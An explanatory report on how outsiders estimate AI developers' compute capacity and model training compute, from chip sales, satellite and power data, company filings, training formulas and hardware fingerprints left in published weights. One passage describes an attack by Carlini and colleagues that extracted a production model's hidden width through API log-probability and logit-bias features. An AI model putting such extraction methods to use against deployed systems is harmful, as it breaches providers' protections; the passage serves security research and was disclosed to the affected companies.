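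- **Chip production.** Their confirmed working systems contained 1.2 million chips of the main types, while public estimates of production added up to between 9.6 and 13.1 million. That implies coverage of 9% to 12.5%.
- **Company holdings.** They had found about 340,000 of the 2.1 to 2.5 million chips that public reports attributed to eight large companies, or about 15%.
- **China.** Their Chinese systems had between 10% and 20% of the national computing performance estimated by IDC, a market research firm.
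- **Large training runs.** For about half of the 25 largest known training runs, they had a system that the developer had used or plausibly could have used. They found official confirmation for only a third.

Pilz and colleagues' overall estimate was 10–20%. Some of the outside figures are very rough. Public estimates of Nvidia's H100 and H200 production alone ranged from 2.5 to 4.5 million chips. The rise from 10–20% to 46% does not measure progress in finding sites, because the newer database uses satellite images, concentrates on the largest sites and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024.

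Coverage varied widely between companies. The 2025 dataset included 43% of the H100s that Meta was thought to own but none of Amazon's or Apple's, and less than 4% of Google's TPUs. Pilz and colleagues suggest that Nvidia and AMD have an incentive to publicize successful projects to attract customers, while Google keeps its chips in its own data centers and gains little by announcing them. A dataset compiled from announcements is therefore least complete for the companies that disclose the least, which are the most important ones to cover when looking for omissions.

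### Starting from chip sales

Outsiders can estimate chip sales without finding the buildings that house the chips. Only a few companies design most of the world's AI chips, and the largest, Nvidia, reports its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales uses Nvidia's comments to investors to divide that revenue among chip models, then divides each model's share by an estimated price to estimate how many were sold. An H100 or the similar H200 sold for between $22,000 and $35,000, depending on the year. For Google's TPUs, the *Methodology* starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which arranges their manufacture.

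These estimates can rarely be tested, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting China. The revenue model's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high and 15% too low respectively. Most of the published ranges are wider than these errors, extending roughly a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

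The next task is to assign the chips to owners. Nvidia has said its four or five biggest customers account for about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership splits that half using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. It attributes about 21% of Nvidia's 2025 data-center revenue to Microsoft and about 13% to Meta. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, counting every kind of chip. A significant minority of chips falls into an "Other" category that has no full breakdown.

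Owners are often not users. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost everything they use, while Google and Meta divide their chips between AI laboratories and other work, such as choosing which advertisements to show. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates of what five developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | Middle estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main evidence |
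|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own figure for electrical power |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A leaked OpenAI memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Known data centers |

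Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates OpenAI's computing capacity from the company's statement that it had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, converting power to chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling at the time. It also makes a separate estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion that year and the going rental price of a chip. The first estimate is 1.74 million H100-equivalents and the second is 1.64 million, so the company's stated capacity is consistent with its reported spending.

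This check is loose, however. The estimate from spending has a 90% range of 1.14 to 2.41 million. If OpenAI had 2.41 million and its power figure covered only 1.74 million, it would have left out 28% of its capacity, and the two estimates would still be compatible. It is also unclear what the 1.9 GW includes. Epoch AI gives a 10% chance that the figure covers whole buildings rather than just computing equipment, and thinks it probably omits the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers. Those chips could add as much as a quarter to the total, and whether they belong in it depends on how OpenAI's capacity is defined.

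### The unassigned chips

Subtracting the chips that the main developers use from the total number that exist leaves a remainder too uncertain to be a reliable guide to hidden capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of those were working if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six. The five developers in the table account for about 6.1 million, which leaves between 6 and 10 million working H100-equivalents that belong to others. The assumption about installation time alone changes this remainder by 4 million, more than twice OpenAI's entire capacity.

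The remainder has many ordinary uses. Smaller developers train their own language models, cloud companies run open-weight models for customers, and other businesses use AI chips for biology, video and audio. Google and Meta need them for search, advertising and recommendations. If one of the five developers were secretly using another 300,000 H100-equivalents through a cloud company, the sales total would already include those chips. Researchers would have counted them in the remainder, with nothing to distinguish them from chips rented by a drug company. They would make up 1.5% of all sales, far less than the error in the total.

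The calculation omits some chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* excludes chips smuggled into China, and the sales data leave out smaller manufacturers. The sales data also include chips that their owners have since retired, though this probably has little effect.

Comparing the sales data with the satellite data is a weaker test for some companies because the two aren't independent. Epoch estimates xAI's chip holdings from its buildings, and does the same in part for Amazon. The totals also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. That is more than OpenAI's estimated capacity nine months earlier.

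### What company accounts add

A company's financial filings sometimes reveal information about other companies. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, signed a contract with Meta worth about $2.3 billion a year. In early 2026, CoreWeave reported that two customers had provided 45% and 20% of its $2 billion in quarterly revenue and that no other customer had provided more than 10%. Epoch AI is almost certain that the two were Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta was therefore paying at most $200 million a quarter, about a third of the contract's full rate, so most of the contracted capacity was probably not yet in use.

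Alphabet, Google's parent company, has said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025. This narrows DeepMind's possible share but doesn't determine it, because the cloud business also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for corporate customers. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share at 46%, with a range from 32% to 67%, and describes part of the calculation as guesswork.

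Anthropic used to be harder to study than OpenAI. The best figure for its capacity at the end of 2025, 1.4 GW, came from a memo that OpenAI had written for investors, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in how its competitor looked. The figure also seemed inconsistent with Anthropic's reported spending. It implied that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic had reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year, only 42% as much as OpenAI. One innocent explanation was that most of Anthropic's growth came late in the year.

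Much more detailed figures have become available since Anthropic filed an S-1 in 2026, the registration statement that a company submits before it first sells shares to the American public. Sacra, a research firm, reports compute and infrastructure expenses of $9.863 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $18.808 billion in the first nine months, up from $4.381 billion in the same months of 2025. If the earlier report of $6.8 billion for all of 2025 was right and used a similar definition, Anthropic's spending rose from an average of less than $1.5 billion a quarter in the first nine months of that year to about $2.4 billion in the last quarter, which fits the innocent explanation.

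It is still difficult to estimate the number of chips from these dollars. At $2.50 per H100-equivalent per hour, $9.863 billion would rent about 1.8 million H100-equivalents for the quarter, and at $1.50 about 3 million. Anthropic's real price is uncertain, partly because it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at higher cost, and the category also includes infrastructure other than chips. The accounts would make it hard to hide several billion dollars of spending, but they leave the chip count uncertain by more than a million H100-equivalents. A company-wide total also doesn't separate customer use from research, or final training runs from experiments.

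### Turbines and electricity

The clearest case of outsiders finding undisclosed equipment comes from xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. In March 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit, took aerial photographs that revealed 20 extra gas turbines there. By July, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the company had approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

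This was easy to check because the turbines stood outdoors, each was large enough to count, and a public document specified how many there should be. Ordinary photographs couldn't show how many were running. That requires thermal images, which record heat. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell whether a data center is operating. The Federation of American Scientists expects useful results from HotSat-2, a thermal satellite launched in March 2026 with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters.

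Even so, extra turbines don't prove that a site has extra chips. A company may install them as spares or because the grid can't deliver power soon enough. The city's utility was a better source for the site's total power. It stated in May 2025 that xAI was receiving 150 MW and had asked for another 150. Estimates based on satellite images of the cooling equipment at Colossus were much less precise, ranging from about 200 to 500 MW.

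Outsiders could estimate a site's IT power more precisely if governments required operators to publish their electricity use. At Google's Omaha site, 237 MW of IT power plus Epoch AI's usual 20% allowance for cooling and other equipment at a Google site gives a facility that could draw about 284 MW. Epoch AI notes that data centers typically average between 60% and 80% of their capacity, so Omaha would use between 1.5 and 2 terawatt-hours a year. A published figure of 1.75 terawatt-hours would then imply between about 210 and 280 MW of IT power, a much narrower range than the 169 to 332 MW estimated from cooling equipment.

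The published electricity figure would have to be for a single site, because a national or company-wide total would mix AI chips with ordinary servers. Even a perfect figure would not show whether Building 3 contains new or old chips, which changes Omaha's total computing capacity by almost a third. Power meters inside the building could record more about how the chips are used, but only the operator can read them.

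### How large an omission would be noticeable

Some companies could omit much more than others without outsiders noticing. Suppose each developer published the middle estimate from the table above as its total for December 2025, but its real capacity was at the top of the range. SpaceXAI would be leaving out 12% of its chips, Anthropic 31%, and DeepMind and Meta's laboratory almost 40%, and Epoch's figures would not clearly contradict any of them. OpenAI would be leaving out 20%, but this understates how much it could omit unnoticed, because the range depends on OpenAI's own statement about its power.

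Outsiders can measure SpaceXAI's capacity best because, at the end of 2025, the company kept most of its chips at two very large, well-studied sites in the Memphis area. The evidence supports optimists about outside measurement in cases like this, since a developer with its chips so concentrated could not have hidden a whole campus for long. But in 2026 the company agreed to rent all of its first Memphis data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, which moved that capacity from SpaceXAI's total to Anthropic's while the chips stayed in the same building.

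The evidence on most developers' total capacity favors those who want inspectors or auditors. Outsiders can estimate how many chips exist, and they can estimate the power at many large sites reasonably well. They are much worse at establishing who uses the chips, because that depends on rental contracts and internal decisions. Google could reassign several hundred thousand H100-equivalents from cloud customers to DeepMind without changing anything visible in a satellite image or a building permit.

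## Can outsiders estimate the compute used to train a particular model?

The American and European thresholds apply to single models, and a company's total capacity does not show how much of it went into any one model. The two standard ways for outsiders to estimate a model's training compute are to count the arithmetic operations the training required, or to count the chips and the hours they ran. When a developer publishes enough information to use both methods, a large mismatch between the estimates suggests that one of its figures is wrong.

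### Counting the arithmetic

The first estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter that training takes for each token. The model first makes a prediction. In this forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP. The training software then works backward through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error. This backward pass takes about four FLOP per parameter, because at every layer the software calculates both how to adjust that layer's parameters and what error to pass to the layer before it.

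Active parameters are the ones that the model uses for a given token. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of the model's parts. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Using all 671 billion in the formula would overestimate its training compute by a factor of about 18. Text used twice in training counts twice toward the number of training tokens.

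The formula is approximate. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from training AI models, gives a typical range of 5 to 8 for the formula's multiplier, depending partly on how much compute is used for attention, the operation in which a model compares each token with others in the same text. Totals can also differ because some sources count a combined multiplication and addition as one operation, while Epoch AI's *Estimation* counts it as two. A published total can therefore be half of what a reader expects even if nothing was left out.

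Outsiders usually get the parameter count and the number of training tokens from the developer's technical report. If the developer has published the weights, they can count the parameters themselves, but they still have to rely on the developer for the number of tokens. Most developers of open-weight models give that number. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the documentation of 41 open-weight releases and found that 37 adequately disclosed the size of their training data. Only two met the full criterion for disclosing the compute of the final training run. Outsiders can therefore often calculate a model's training compute when the developer has not published it.

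### Counting the chips and hours

The second estimate is:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilization

Outsiders get the number of chips and the training time from technical reports, news stories or, occasionally, satellite images of the data center. Some developers publish only the product of the two, in chip-hours. Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's specifications and depends on the number format, because chips work faster with less precise numbers.

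Utilization is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines it as the tokens processed per second, times the FLOP each token requires, divided by the peak speed. Chips fall short of their peak largely because they spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Large training runs typically reach 30–50%, according to Epoch AI, but outsiders seldom know the figure for a particular run. In one analysis of what drives the growth of training compute, Epoch AI had utilization estimates for only 22 models.

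Epoch AI estimated the training compute of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, from its reported chip time. The developer reported about 2,500 days of work by a single V100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch assumed that training used 16-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and that utilization was 30%. Multiplying the peak by the utilization and the number of seconds gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. At 50% utilization, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP. Because of this uncertainty, Epoch prefers to count the arithmetic operations when it has the inputs.

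### Checking DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek published enough about V3 for outsiders to make both estimates. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company pretrained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2.664 million hours of work by H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Counting the arithmetic gives:

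6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives the H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers as 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At that speed, the chips could have performed 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2.664 million hours. The implied utilization is 3.3 ÷ 9.5, or about 35%, which is normal for a large run. If DeepSeek had reported one million hours, the implied utilization would have been 92%, and readers would have had good reason to doubt that figure. DeepSeek did some of the arithmetic with faster 8-bit numbers, so 35% of the 16-bit peak is a convenient benchmark but doesn't precisely measure how fully the chips were used.

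*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) later reported DeepSeek's own measurements. The company's 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day at a utilization of 38.9%, or 43.7% by a method that counts more of the attention arithmetic. These utilization figures correspond to 6.7 and 7.6 FLOP per active parameter per token, both within the range in *Hugging Carbon*, so the shortcut of using six probably explains most of the difference between them and the 35% estimate. At 272.8 billion tokens a day, the run would have taken 54 days and about 2.67 million chip-hours.

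The disclosed run is therefore plausible, but this check would not detect a report that understated tokens and chip-hours by the same proportion. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* also gives a rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which for 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the reported total of 2,664,000. DeepSeek may have calculated its total from this rate instead of adding up logged hours. If so, the number of tokens cancels out of the comparison, which then tests only whether the chips could have worked at the stated speed. If DeepSeek had trained on 29.6 trillion tokens but halved both the tokens and the hours in its report, the implied utilization would still be 35%.

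Published weights would not reveal that change, because the number of parameters stays the same however many tokens the model reads, although weights can hold other traces of the hardware used to train them. Later DeepSeek models may also be harder to check. Islam and Zaman scored the company's releases on 24 indicators of pretraining disclosure, and the score fell from 6 for the first three entries to 5, 4 and then 3.

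### The dispute over $5.6 million

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* also started an argument about cost. It counts another 119,000 chip-hours for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, the later stages that make a model more useful and better behaved. The total of 2.788 million chip-hours comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. The report states that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data.

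Many headlines treated the figure as the cost of creating the model. In *DeepSeek Debates*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) called that wrong and compared it to mistaking the cost of one item on a bill of materials for the cost of the whole product. They believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. DeepSeek shared these chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and the two used them for trading, research and inference as well as training. Patel and colleagues estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion in total, plus $944 million to operate.

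Both sets of figures could be right. The $5.6 million is a notional rent for one project, while the $1.6 billion would be the price of all the equipment. The cluster that trained V3 had 2,048 chips, about 4% of the supposed 50,000, and all 50,000 could have supplied the run's 2.788 million chip-hours in less than two and a half days. The size of the final run is therefore almost no evidence of how much hardware the company had. The rent also depends on the assumed price. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the range Denain and Wu use for other Chinese developers, the run would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

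DeepSeek stated its definition, so publishing the narrow figure was not under-reporting. Outsiders also have less information for checking SemiAnalysis's estimate than for checking DeepSeek's figure. Anyone can redo DeepSeek's multiplication, but Patel and colleagues present the chip numbers as beliefs and refer readers to a separate model for the details.

### Models with secret parameter counts

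OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose how many parameters or training tokens they used for their leading models. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) looked for public estimates of training compute for a sample of 62 models, mainly in Epoch AI's data. All 35 open-weight models had an estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed models did not, including all those from 2026. The sample doesn't include every model, but outsiders seem to know least about the newest closed models.

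Outsiders can estimate a closed model's training compute from its benchmark scores. Epoch AI collects scores for models whose training compute is known, fits a curve relating score to compute for each benchmark, and uses the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the closed model's score. If models trained with 10^25 FLOP score 60% and models trained with 10^26 FLOP score 70%, a closed model that scores 65% would get an estimate of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch combines the results from many benchmarks, checks that they hold up when it leaves some scores out, and accounts for how much hardware the developer had.

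The benchmark method assumes that the closed model's developer used compute about as efficiently as the developers of the models it is compared with. For leading models of 2024, Epoch therefore limited the comparison to models at least roughly as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of four each year. A developer one year ahead of its competitors could match their scores with a quarter of the compute, and the method would overestimate its compute fourfold. A developer that reported only a quarter of its actual compute could therefore explain the gap between its figure and the estimate by claiming to be a year ahead.

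More compute also doesn't reliably produce higher scores. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Epoch's estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less pretraining compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. xAI's Grok 4 used an exceptionally large amount of pretraining, but evaluators did not find it much better than smaller competitors.

Reports about hardware can provide a more direct estimate. Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and another organization's estimate of the cluster to conclude that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for between 90 and 165 days. At 40% utilization, the two low figures imply 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the two high ones 5.6 × 10^26. If utilization could be between 30% and 50%, the range widens to between 9 × 10^25 and 7 × 10^26, and its lower end falls just below the American threshold. The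 extremes are less probable than the middle because the low figures are unlikely to both be right, as are the high ones.

A model's price and speed also offer clues to its size, because a larger model needs more arithmetic and memory traffic for every token it produces. But a company can change its profit margin without changing its model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic's serving costs fell from 88% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 15% a year later. An outsider looking only at prices could mistake this nearly sixfold change for a much smaller model. Speed depends heavily on the hardware. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, DeepSeek's engineers calculate a theoretical limit of 67 tokens per second for V3 on one kind of network and about 1,200 on a much faster one.

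For a short time, researchers could measure the width of a closed language model. The width is the length of the list of numbers that the model's last layer converts into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It is usually a few thousand, while the vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, so the scores can vary in only a few thousand independent ways, however many prompts a user sends. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) sent enough prompts to count these independent ways. On an open model whose true width is 2,048, their method gave 2,047.

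Commercial APIs didn't show users all the scores, but some showed the most likely tokens and let users raise or lower the score of any token. Carlini and colleagues used these two features to reconstruct the rest. They found widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for two older OpenAI models, and measured the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $200. They told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. Even before those changes, the method revealed only one of the numbers needed to calculate the parameter count, and it didn't reveal the number of training tokens.

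Epoch AI labels each entry in its database of models according to how uncertain it is. The 90% intervals in its documentation are very wide for models with few published details:

| Label | 90% interval | Typical basis | Range around an estimate of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | Published inputs, or only utilization unknown | 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | A further gap, such as an unstated number format | 10^25 to 10^27 |
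| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | Training time and hardware both unreported | 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^27 |

Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of an entry it labels "speculative". The label reflects whichever of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size is most uncertain, so the compute estimate can be more certain than the label suggests. The largest known training run in a summary by Epoch AI is still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This is weak evidence that nobody has trained a larger model, because few newer closed models have estimates. Outsiders also disagreed about the size of xAI's biggest run. Transformer mentions estimates of around 10^26 and 10^27, and considers the higher one dubious.

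### How much research compute goes into final runs

Even an exact figure for the final run would leave out most of what a company spends on research compute, judging from the three companies for which outsiders have been able to make the comparison. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their research and development (R&D) spending on compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of the final runs behind the companies' released models, and added an earlier estimate for OpenAI:

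| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. To find the cost of a final run, Denain and Wu divided its estimated FLOP by the chips' effective speed to get chip-hours, then multiplied by a rental price. They assumed that companies pay for a model's compute about a quarter before its release, so they matched MiniMax's spending up to September 2025 with models that it released up to December. The real delay varies. For example, Epoch thinks that GPT-4.5's training ended in September 2024, but OpenAI didn't release the model until February 2025. For companies that release only a few large models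 a year, a small change in the dates can move a major training run into or out of the comparison.

Individual estimates also have a large effect on the shares. MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated final-run spending, but its cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, though that is a lower bound because Denain and Wu couldn't also remove the research behind those models from the total. MiniMax's total spending is uncertain too, since a separate breakdown by Epoch AI gives $142 million for just the first nine months of 2025, almost the same as the $141 million Denain and Wu use for 12 months. If the nine-month figure is right, the true share is lower than 22.6%.

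OpenAI's total comes from documents it showed investors in September 2024, which included a forecast for the last quarter. The documents spread part of the research spending over several years, and Epoch AI had to guess the number of years and chose two. If it were three, the total would be $6 billion, and final runs would make up about 8% of it.

These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. If OpenAI's other research achieved half the utilization of its final runs, the final runs would still have accounted for a minority of the actual FLOP, about 18% instead of 9.6%. But Denain and Wu acknowledge that estimates for three companies, each with wide error bars, can't establish what is normal for the industry.

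Their results suggest that an earlier assumption was too low, at least for recent models. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) assumed, based on evidence from older models such as GPT-3, that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run. The three newer shares imply that total R&D compute cost about 4 to 10 times as much as the final runs. The comparison is loose, because the newer totals cover all of a company's research, whereas Cottier and colleagues considered one model at a time.

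Denain and Wu hoped that more companies would disclose their spending when they went public. Anthropic's filing has since provided a total, but not the breakdown they would need. Tom's Hardware calculates from the filing that the company spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't say how it divides the costs between them. If its final training runs took the same share of that spending as at the other three companies, they cost between about $570 million and $1.3 billion in those six months.

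### What counts as training

Recent training methods also make it less clear what a compute figure should include. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to a problem, the training software grades them, and the model learns from the grades. Writing the answers is inference, which takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, and some answers may never be used to update the model. Developers rarely publish how many tokens their models generate this way, so outsiders can't easily apply the first formula.

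The second formula also becomes less reliable, because chips generate text far less efficiently than they train on it. For Chinese developers' chips, Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for reinforcement learning, although an appendix to the same article gives 1–10% for reinforcement learning. A million H800-hours would be 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP at 35% utilization but only 1.8 × 10^23 at 5%. For OpenAI's o-series, an early family of models that relied on reinforcement learning, Epoch AI could say only that the extra training took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the underlying model.

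Synthetic data, which is training text written by another model, can change a total much more. Suppose a developer trains a small model with 3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens that DeepSeek-V3 wrote. Training the small model takes 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Writing the text takes another 7.4 × 10^22, which brings the total to 9.2 × 10^22. If the total also includes the training of DeepSeek-V3, it rises to 3.4 × 10^24, almost 190 times the first figure. Each of the three totals is correct under some definition, and the American laws don't mention the generation of synthetic data.

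Developers also build new models from old ones. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 from V3's base model, and used a model from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning. The 5,000 GPU hours reported for V3's post-training equal only two and a half hours on the full cluster, so they probably don't include the compute used to build that R1 model. Epoch AI avoids some of the confusion by including a reused base model's compute in the total and recording fine-tuning separately.

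Other researchers count different stages of training, sometimes within a single chart. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, compares the model's training compute with that of several others. The total for the report's own model excludes reinforcement learning. The total for one competitor covers only a late training stage of a trillion tokens, not the pretraining before it. For another, the number of tokens is an assumption carried over from the previous generation. The report lists these differences, but a reader who copied the numbers without the notes could easily mistake a difference in scope for an omission.

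### Models near a legal threshold

For some models, outsiders can tell with confidence whether training compute exceeded a legal threshold. DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP is about one-thirtieth of the American threshold, so the model would be well below it even if the true figure were 10 times higher. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is closer, but the model would still be just under it if the true figure were three times higher.

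It is much harder to tell whether a closed model exceeded a compute threshold. To be reasonably sure that a model exceeded 10^26 FLOP, an outsider with a speculative estimate would need a central figure above 3 × 10^27, six times the largest run that Epoch has listed. Suppose a developer used 3 × 10^26 FLOP but reported 9 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold. An outside estimate of 2 × 10^26 that could be off by a factor of three would not contradict the report. Outsiders would also need other evidence to decide when such a gap is suspicious.

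Outsiders can estimate training compute most reliably for open-weight models, whose developers already publish most of the inputs. For the closed models that the laws mainly target, the evidence supports the case for auditors or inspectors. Requiring every developer to publish its active parameters, training tokens and chip-hours would narrow the gap between open and closed models, because outsiders could then catch inconsistent figures. They would still miss a company that understated its tokens and chip-hours in the same proportion, which an auditor could discover from the training logs.

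## What published model weights reveal about undisclosed hardware

Outsiders who estimate compute from chip counts and hours need to know which chips a developer used, and many developers don't say. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models for download, audited the roughly 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform as of early May 2026. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the audit found no public sign of the training hardware for more than 40% of the models, and signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 of 3,876, or 41%.

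The software searched each model's page, linked code and linked paper for terms that suggest a disclosure of training hardware. A strong term was enough to count as a disclosure, while a language model assessed weaker ones. One of the strong terms was CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, which a developer may mention only to explain how to run the finished model. Some of the 1,581 models may therefore not actually disclose their training hardware. The software could also miss disclosures made elsewhere, since some details about Chinese developers appear only in Chinese-language announcements.

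The hardware used to train closed models is no better documented. Epoch AI's database of notable models lists training hardware for only 38% of them, and Ríos and colleagues infer that developers directly disclosed it for even fewer. Public reports link OpenAI and Anthropic to chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, but neither company discloses which chips it used to train which model.

### How a chip's layout gets into the weights

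When a model's weights are public, outsiders can sometimes find the missing information in them. On November 12, 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a small nonprofit research group, used only files that anyone can download to publish evidence about six recent models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. According to Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, all six began on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which require an American license for export to China.

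Before training starts, software gives every weight a starting value, a step called initialization. A generator calculates these random-looking values from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. PyTorch, the most widely used software for training models on Nvidia chips, uses a generator called Philox when it runs on graphics chips, as *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (2026) explains.

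A large model needs billions of starting values, so PyTorch divides the work of generating them among many parallel workers called threads. Each thread has its own sequence of random numbers. After placing a number, the thread skips ahead by the total number of threads to place the next. In *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, Kasanmascheff repeats DePue's simplified example. With 48 threads, the first thread fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 threads, it puts the same three numbers at positions 1, 41 and 81. Position 41 therefore holds the first thread's second number if there are 40 threads, but the forty-first thread's first number if there are 48.

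The number of threads on a real chip depends on its number of processors, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. Hopper chips such as the H100 have 132, Blackwell B200s and B300s have 148, and Blackwell GB200s and GB300s have 152. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* gives 2,048 threads per processor for large sets of weights, so a thread's successive numbers land 270,336 positions apart on a Hopper chip, 303,104 apart on a B200 or B300, and 311,296 apart on a GB200 or GB300. The first 270,336 values are the same on all these chips, so the difference appears only in larger blocks of weights.

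Training changes most of a model's starting weights, but not all. A language model has a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary. Some tokens never appear in the training text, and their rows can keep their exact starting values. Other weights change during training but still slightly resemble their starting values, and a statistical test across many weights can detect the resemblance.

### Matching the values to a chip

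DePue had to work backward from the surviving values without knowing the seed or the chip. He searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for the ones that best reproduced the published weights. He measured each match in sigma, or standard deviations above ordinary random variation. With so many attempts, some will match by accident, and he calculated that the best accidental match should reach about 8 sigma. The strongest match for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 sigma. He also tested the recovered settings on weights he had kept out of the search.

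Coincidence is therefore very unlikely, but DePue's method of inferring hardware from the layout could still be systematically wrong. He tested it on 24 models whose developers had publicly named their hardware, and it was right every time. One was Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, which has the 152-processor layout. Nvidia says it used GB200s for one phase of that model's training. Even with no errors in 24 cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 12% at the 95% confidence level.

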